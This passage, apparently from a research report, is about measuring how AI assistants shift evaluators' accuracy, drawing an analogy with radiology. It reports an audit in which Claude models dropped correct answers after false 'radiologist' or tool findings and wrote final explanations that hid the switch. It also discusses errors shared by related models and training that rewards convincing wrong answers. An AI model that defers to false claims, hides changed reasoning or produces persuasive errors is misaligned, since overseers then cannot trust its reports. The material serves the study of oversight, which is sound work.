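An AI model can also be the reader in such a study. In an August 2026 audit, Roy and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model first answered from the image alone, then answered again after receiving a false finding, made by reversing the correct one. The false finding was presented either as the output of an image-analysis tool that the model could call or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. Some counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

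| Model | Right alone | Abandoned after the tool's false finding | Abandoned after the "radiologist's" false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 of 17 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 15 of 20 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Opus 5 | 13 of 18 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The last two columns give the harmful switch rate, defined earlier for clinicians. With the false tool, the four models lost 75, 35, 15 and 6 points of accuracy.

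The difference between the columns doesn't prove that the models gave more weight to radiologists than to tools, because the radiologist's sentence always reached the model, while the tool's finding appeared only if the model requested it. Sonnet 5 requested it in 8 of its 15 cases, so the false finding could have affected only 8 of its right answers, and it changed 3 of them. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false. False findings may therefore have had little effect on Opus 5 because it ignored the tool, in which case correct findings wouldn't help it either.

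The models' written reasons almost never mentioned a conflict with the new finding. Opus 5 first described the diaphragm as normal, then as abnormal after reading the radiologist's sentence. An investigator who read only the final explanation would not know that the answer had changed, so recording the first answer is essential.

Using AI readers simplifies part of the study design, because a new session has no memory of the last one and needs no washout period. But four models from one company are a small, closely related sample, and the audit was a pilot that used 20 of a planned 251 questions.

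Other work with AI readers has found opposite effects that an average would hide. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave an AI judge a right or wrong belief before a debate. Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 2 to 8 points when the belief was right and lowered it by 5 to 9 points when it was wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that detailed records of how work was done made some AI overseers reject correct work, the equivalent of clinicians losing specificity, but did not make them miss more errors.

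### Where the analogy weakens

Injected errors, unaided baselines and break-even rates carry over to AI oversight with little change, but the reference standard is harder to transfer. A biopsy can show whether a tumour was malignant, but there is often no equally firm way to establish whether a long AI answer was sound. Shi and colleagues accepted sets of questions if at least 90% of the reference answers were reliable. That is a sensible minimum, but errors in the other 10% can considerably distort the measured loss in accuracy.

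Suppose an assistant is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and evaluators' accuracy rises 5 points when it is right and falls 30 when it is wrong. If a random 10% of the reference answers are wrong, the assistant will appear wrong on 180 questions, though it was right on half of them. On that half, the 5-point gain is scored as a 5-point loss, so the measured loss falls from 30 points to 17.5. If the reference answers instead repeat the assistant's mistakes, some of the loss will be scored as a gain. This can happen when an expert panel sees the AI output before setting the reference answers.

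Planting a known fault avoids part of this problem. *Tampered ML* (2026) gives AI judges two versions of a research proposal that differ by one inserted flaw, so the investigators know which is worse. The paper warns that real proposals have several interacting weaknesses and no clean version for comparison, so its accuracy figures are probably optimistic.

**Shared errors** are a second difference. A diagnostic AI does not cause the tumour it examines, but an assistant may come from the same family as the model whose work it checks, as in the DeepMind experiment, and may then miss the faults that model tends to make. Suppose 100 answers are faulty, and each fault the assistant misses lowers evaluators' chance of catching it by 30 percentage points. If the assistant misses 20 faults, evaluators overlook 6 more than they would alone, and if shared weaknesses raise its misses to 50, they overlook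 15 more. Testing an assistant only on a different model's work could therefore understate its error rate, even if the loss per error was measured correctly.

Choosing an assistant from a different company probably helps only partly. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and models. Because people make somewhat different mistakes, they can catch some faults that both models miss, but they can also lose more accuracy by following the assistant.

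Persuasive errors make the estimate even less certain. Training on human approval can reward an AI for wrong answers that look right, whereas a tumour's appearance doesn't adapt to the radiologist. The AI's remaining errors may therefore be unusually convincing, in which case a study that uses ordinary mistakes will underestimate the loss of accuracy. The error rate may also be misleading, because a system that is rarely wrong could still do great harm if its errors fall on the most important questions.

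Investigators can allow for this by calculating a worst case as well as an average. In the experiment with three candidate answers, raters working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, so errors that convinced every rater would have lowered accuracy on those questions by 36.7 points instead of 16.1. With the same gain from Sonnet's correct answers, the break-even error rate would fall from 31% to 17%. It could fall further if the convincing errors were on questions that people usually get right alone.
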